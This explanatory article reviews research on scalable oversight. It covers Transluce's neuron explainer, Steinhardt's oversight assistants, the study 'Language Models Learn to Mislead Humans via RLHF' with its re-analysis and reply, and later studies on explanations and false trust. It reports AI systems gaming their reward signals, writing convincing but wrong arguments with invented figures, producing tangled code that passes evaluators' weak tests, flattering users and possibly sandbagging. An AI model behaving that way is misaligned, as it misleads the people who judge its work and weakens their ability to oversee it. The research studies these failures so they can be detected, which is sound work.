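In 2022 Zhong and colleagues suggested using their method to describe what activates a neuron. Transluce, the organisation that Steinhardt heads, has since trained a model to do this. A language model proposes a description of the texts that activate a neuron. A second model uses only that description to predict how active the neuron will be on various texts, and the program compares these predictions with the neuron's real activity. The best descriptions then become training data for a specialised explainer. Transluce's explainer, built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, outperformed the much larger GPT-4 at this task. The team used the explainer's descriptions to investigate why many models rate 9.11 as larger than 9.8.

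Steinhardt argues that many oversight tasks have answers that are hard to find but much easier to check. For example, finding a prompt that makes a chatbot encourage self-harm may take a long search, but the harm in the chatbot's reply is usually easy to recognise. Automatic checking can therefore provide large amounts of training data for specialised oversight assistants. Steinhardt thinks these assistants could become better than people at examining AI systems before general-purpose models do.

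In his September talk *Oversight Foundation Models*, Steinhardt (2026) described a plan to train such assistants on many experiments on the model they are meant to explain. People could then ask in ordinary language whether that model deliberately underperforms or has a goal it would not admit to. His team has trained assistants with up to 1.1 trillion parameters, so the approach is no longer limited to small, specialised explainers.

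The main weakness is that a proposer trained on a verifier's scores may learn to write descriptions that suit the verifier but do not help people. A reader raised this concern about Transluce's explainer. Steinhardt replied that its score depends on the neuron's real activity, not on another model's rating of the explanation. He added that the explainer could still raise its score by wording descriptions to suit the model that makes the predictions, and that this was probably happening. When the team checked examples by hand, the higher-scoring descriptions did seem better.

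In a small experiment in the 2023 paper, Zhong and colleagues had a language model propose descriptions of small groups of texts, score them itself and train on the ones it scored highest. Average validity rose from 0.22 to 0.37 by the model's own scoring. Crowdworkers also found the descriptions more valid after training, but the average by their judgement rose only from 0.07 to 0.10, about a fifth as much.

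Having people rate the explanations would not remove the risk, because a model can also learn to produce errors that people miss. Steinhardt proposes judging an oversight assistant by whether people who have used it can correctly answer detailed questions about the AI system it examined.

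## Helping people judge AI output

In the lecture on scalable oversight, Zhong uses the example of an AI system that writes research papers and is trained on reviewers' ratings. The system could raise its ratings without improving the research. It could make fancier plots, add unnecessary mathematical proofs, cite and praise the reviewers' own papers, overclaim, or try many settings and report only the best. To find out whether the research is good, someone would have to review the code, run a study with people, or reproduce the result in another setting, which takes far longer than reading the paper.

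Zhong connects the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to maximise it. Exam results and citation counts are familiar cases. With language models, a confident wrong answer may earn a higher rating than one that admits uncertainty, and a model may please users by agreeing with their politics.

In an undated lecture, Zhong recommends scalable oversight to other researchers as neglected, tractable and important. Few people were working on it, so there was less risk that someone else would publish first. Several methods had already proved effective. AI systems were taking on more complex tasks, and it would be "catastrophic" if people could not control the powerful ones. The lecture's timeline of AI progress runs up to Sora, OpenAI's 2024 video model, and then jumps to "2050, Superintelligence?" Under that heading Zhong lists running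 a company, automating AI research and curing cancer, and adds that people are not yet prepared to oversee AI on such tasks. The 2050 date is a guess from around 2024, when Zhong also judged the field to be neglected. Researchers have since published many studies of how people judge AI output.

### Training on flawed judgements

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested the argument with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They took two 7-billion-parameter models and compared each one's outputs before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python code for difficult programming problems.

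Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged answers to the reading questions. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators did not know which version of a model they were judging, and they earned more for correct judgements.

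The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, which imitate human ratings. One was trained on people's judgements of argued answers to this kind of question, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' responses.

The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they built a substitute. In a pilot study, their evaluators checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest of the benchmark's tests for that problem (there are about 34 per problem), counting a test as easy if many of the original model's programs passed it. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63). The program's actual correctness had a lower correlation with their verdicts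 (0.49).

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading experiment and by 18.3 in programming. This rate covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase did not come from the trained model facing harder questions. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

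The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness does not explain the result. A few gullible people cannot account for it either, because between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, made more errors after the model's training.

The evaluators' comments help explain what changed. Before RLHF, the reading model often invented irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible. In one case it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic figures, and the evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree. After RLHF, the programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions (named blocks that each do one job),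 so evaluators had to rely on their tests. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five of those tests, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first.

For the programming task, the researchers rewarded the model for satisfying a copy of people's checking habits, rather than having people rate its programs. They then measured whether people with those habits accepted more wrong programs, so some increase was likely from the start. Still, the training didn't use the evaluators' own tests, and the weakness in their checking was real.

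Wen and colleagues also trained both models with rewards for true correctness, which for programs meant passing every test. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

The team then tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity. Probes had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. But on the RLHF-trained model, the probe did little better than chance.

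### The re-analysis and the reply

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) reported serious problems in that study's code. They had planned to build on the study and noticed odd behaviour when they reran it. They posted their analysis on LessWrong, an online forum, in December 2025, and a version later appeared in the blog track of ICLR 2026.

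Their main criticism concerns the reading experiments. During training, the code cut each passage off after fewer than 500 tokens. The critics asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86–89% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage. The model being trained could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could not check it, so training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded.

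With the original code, Chandna and colleagues reproduced the paper's pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy. The trained model also gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original study it stayed around 50%.

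They attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, but their results do not quite support this. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new instructions must also have made some difference. They tested only the Chatbot Arena reward model and did not repeat the human evaluation.

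The programming experiment has milder versions of the same fault. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that training but said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

Wen and colleagues replied in the LessWrong post that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They said they had never instructed the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They also pointed out that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They stood by their claim that the deception was unintended, but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

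The reply is only partly convincing. A person with three minutes can look something up in the passage, as the study's evaluators could, but the reward model did not have the passage. The paper also described its method as "a standard RLHF pipeline" and did not mention the missing text. In the earlier experiments Wen and colleagues cite as precedents, judges could not read the whole passage either, but they had other help, such as verified quotations or a debate between two sides.

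The re-analysis gives no reason to doubt that evaluators accepted more of the trained models' wrong outputs. But the reading results now support a much narrower conclusion, that a model can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate if neither it nor its reward has access to the facts. They are weak evidence about well-built RLHF systems. The programming result holds up better, although it rests on ten evaluators and a simulated reward. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the underlying risk, and say that systems trained on users' feedback have already shown it. Other researchers continue to build on the study. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, published in November 2026, still describes it as the closest prior result.

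### Newer studies

Two later papers examine how training affects a model's persuasiveness. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80% and also increased misleading language. On a test of political neutrality, vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. These figures describe the model's language, not whether readers believed it.

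*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a model's explanation helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. It followed a model through its training, using wrong answers to school maths problems that raters had accepted before seeing any working. Raters who then read the working caught 72% of these errors before the model was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, a simpler alternative to RLHF, but only 60% afterwards. This matches the pattern Wen and colleagues reported and comes from ordinary published models, although the raters were themselves language models.

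The researchers also tested 19 students on harder maths problems. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly from the answer alone and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. The working gave them little help, but the difference is too small to show that it made their judgements worse.

The other recent human studies compare ways of presenting an answer, not models before and after RLHF. They mostly find that explanations make people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed correct advice 69.9% of the time without an explanation and 74.6% with one. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one. There is no good evidence that explanations made people better at telling right advice from wrong, because although only the first difference is statistically significant, a direct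 test found no difference between the two effects.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations also made people rely on the AI more, and much of the increase came from cases where it was wrong. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the researchers expected explanations that mention uncertainty to help people decide when to disagree, but the type of explanation made no difference to how often they followed wrong advice. However, some participants said they spotted errors when an explanation didn't match the evidence beside it.

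Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tried showing both sides. They gave high school graduates difficult science and maths questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong. The false positive rates below are calculated from the reported accuracy figures.

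| What participants saw with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Explanation in favour of the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Participants who saw the full reasoning made as many correct judgements as those who saw arguments for and against an answer, so Palod and colleagues go too far in concluding that only the arguments really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The group that saw both sides had the lowest false positive rate, but with 25 people in each group and about 100 wrong answers, its six-point gap from the answer-only group could easily be chance.

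People may also lack firm preferences for a reward model to learn. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked people to compare texts and then secretly swapped some of their choices. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. In a separate experiment, Wu corrupted the ratings used to train reward models. The models' scores on the usual accuracy check hardly changed, even when a sixth to a third of the ratings were wrong and the reward signal had fallen by half.

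In the fact-checking experiments of Bridgers and colleagues, the model was more accurate than human raters when its confidence was high and less accurate when it was low. Letting the model decide high-confidence cases and sending the rest to people can therefore be more accurate than relying on either alone.

### Splitting programs into pieces

In his lecture, Zhong presents decomposition as one way to make evaluation easier. A summary of a whole book is hard to check, but a person can check summaries of paragraphs, then of chapters built from them. A language model's program for a hard problem is often nearly right, but a person has to understand it before they can repair it. In their 2024 paper on competitive programming, Wen, Zhong and colleagues applied decomposition to code by having a model divide each program into pieces that each handle one part of the task.

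A program can be divided in many ways, and some are no easier to follow than the original. The researchers recorded people trying to repair programs divided in different ways. They scored each version by its "assistive value", which depends on whether people could repair it and how quickly. They then gave these records to a language model as examples and had it criticise new divisions, improve them and pick the best.

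In a study with 177 hours of human work, this help let non-experts solve 33.3% more problems and work 3.3 times as fast. They matched unaided experts. The score depends on what people manage to do with a program, not on whether they approve of it, so a program gains nothing by merely looking right. The score also encourages clear code, unlike the tangled code in the RLHF study.

However, the programs in this test came from a model that had not been trained to satisfy weak checks. Wen and colleagues later pointed out that researchers had seldom tested oversight methods, including decomposition, on subtle and misleading errors. Decomposition could be less effective on such errors because each piece might look right on its own.

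### Testing explanations by prediction

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2024), Yanda Chen, Zhong and colleagues judged a model's explanations by whether they help people predict its other answers, rather than by the common test of whether they sound reasonable. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about how the model reaches its answers.

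The researchers had a language model write many related questions for each explanation. People used the explanation to predict how the model would answer them, and the researchers compared these predictions with its real answers. They called the share of correct predictions the explanation's precision. If an explanation lets a reader predict ten answers and seven are correct, its precision is 70%. A second measure, generality, reflects the variety of questions the explanation covers, since an explanation that applies only to eagles would be precise but not very useful.

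They tested models including GPT-4 on factual questions that take several steps of reasoning, and on choosing which of two responses people would prefer. The models' explanations had low precision, and those people found more plausible were not more precise. Training a model to give explanations people like may therefore not make its behaviour easier to predict.

Newer models may do better on this test. Zhu, Truong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Harry Mayne and colleagues in which models' explanations helped predict their behaviour, but add that this does not make it easier to check whether an answer is right. In the penguin example, if the model does say that penguins can fly, its explanation passes the test even though its answer is wrong.
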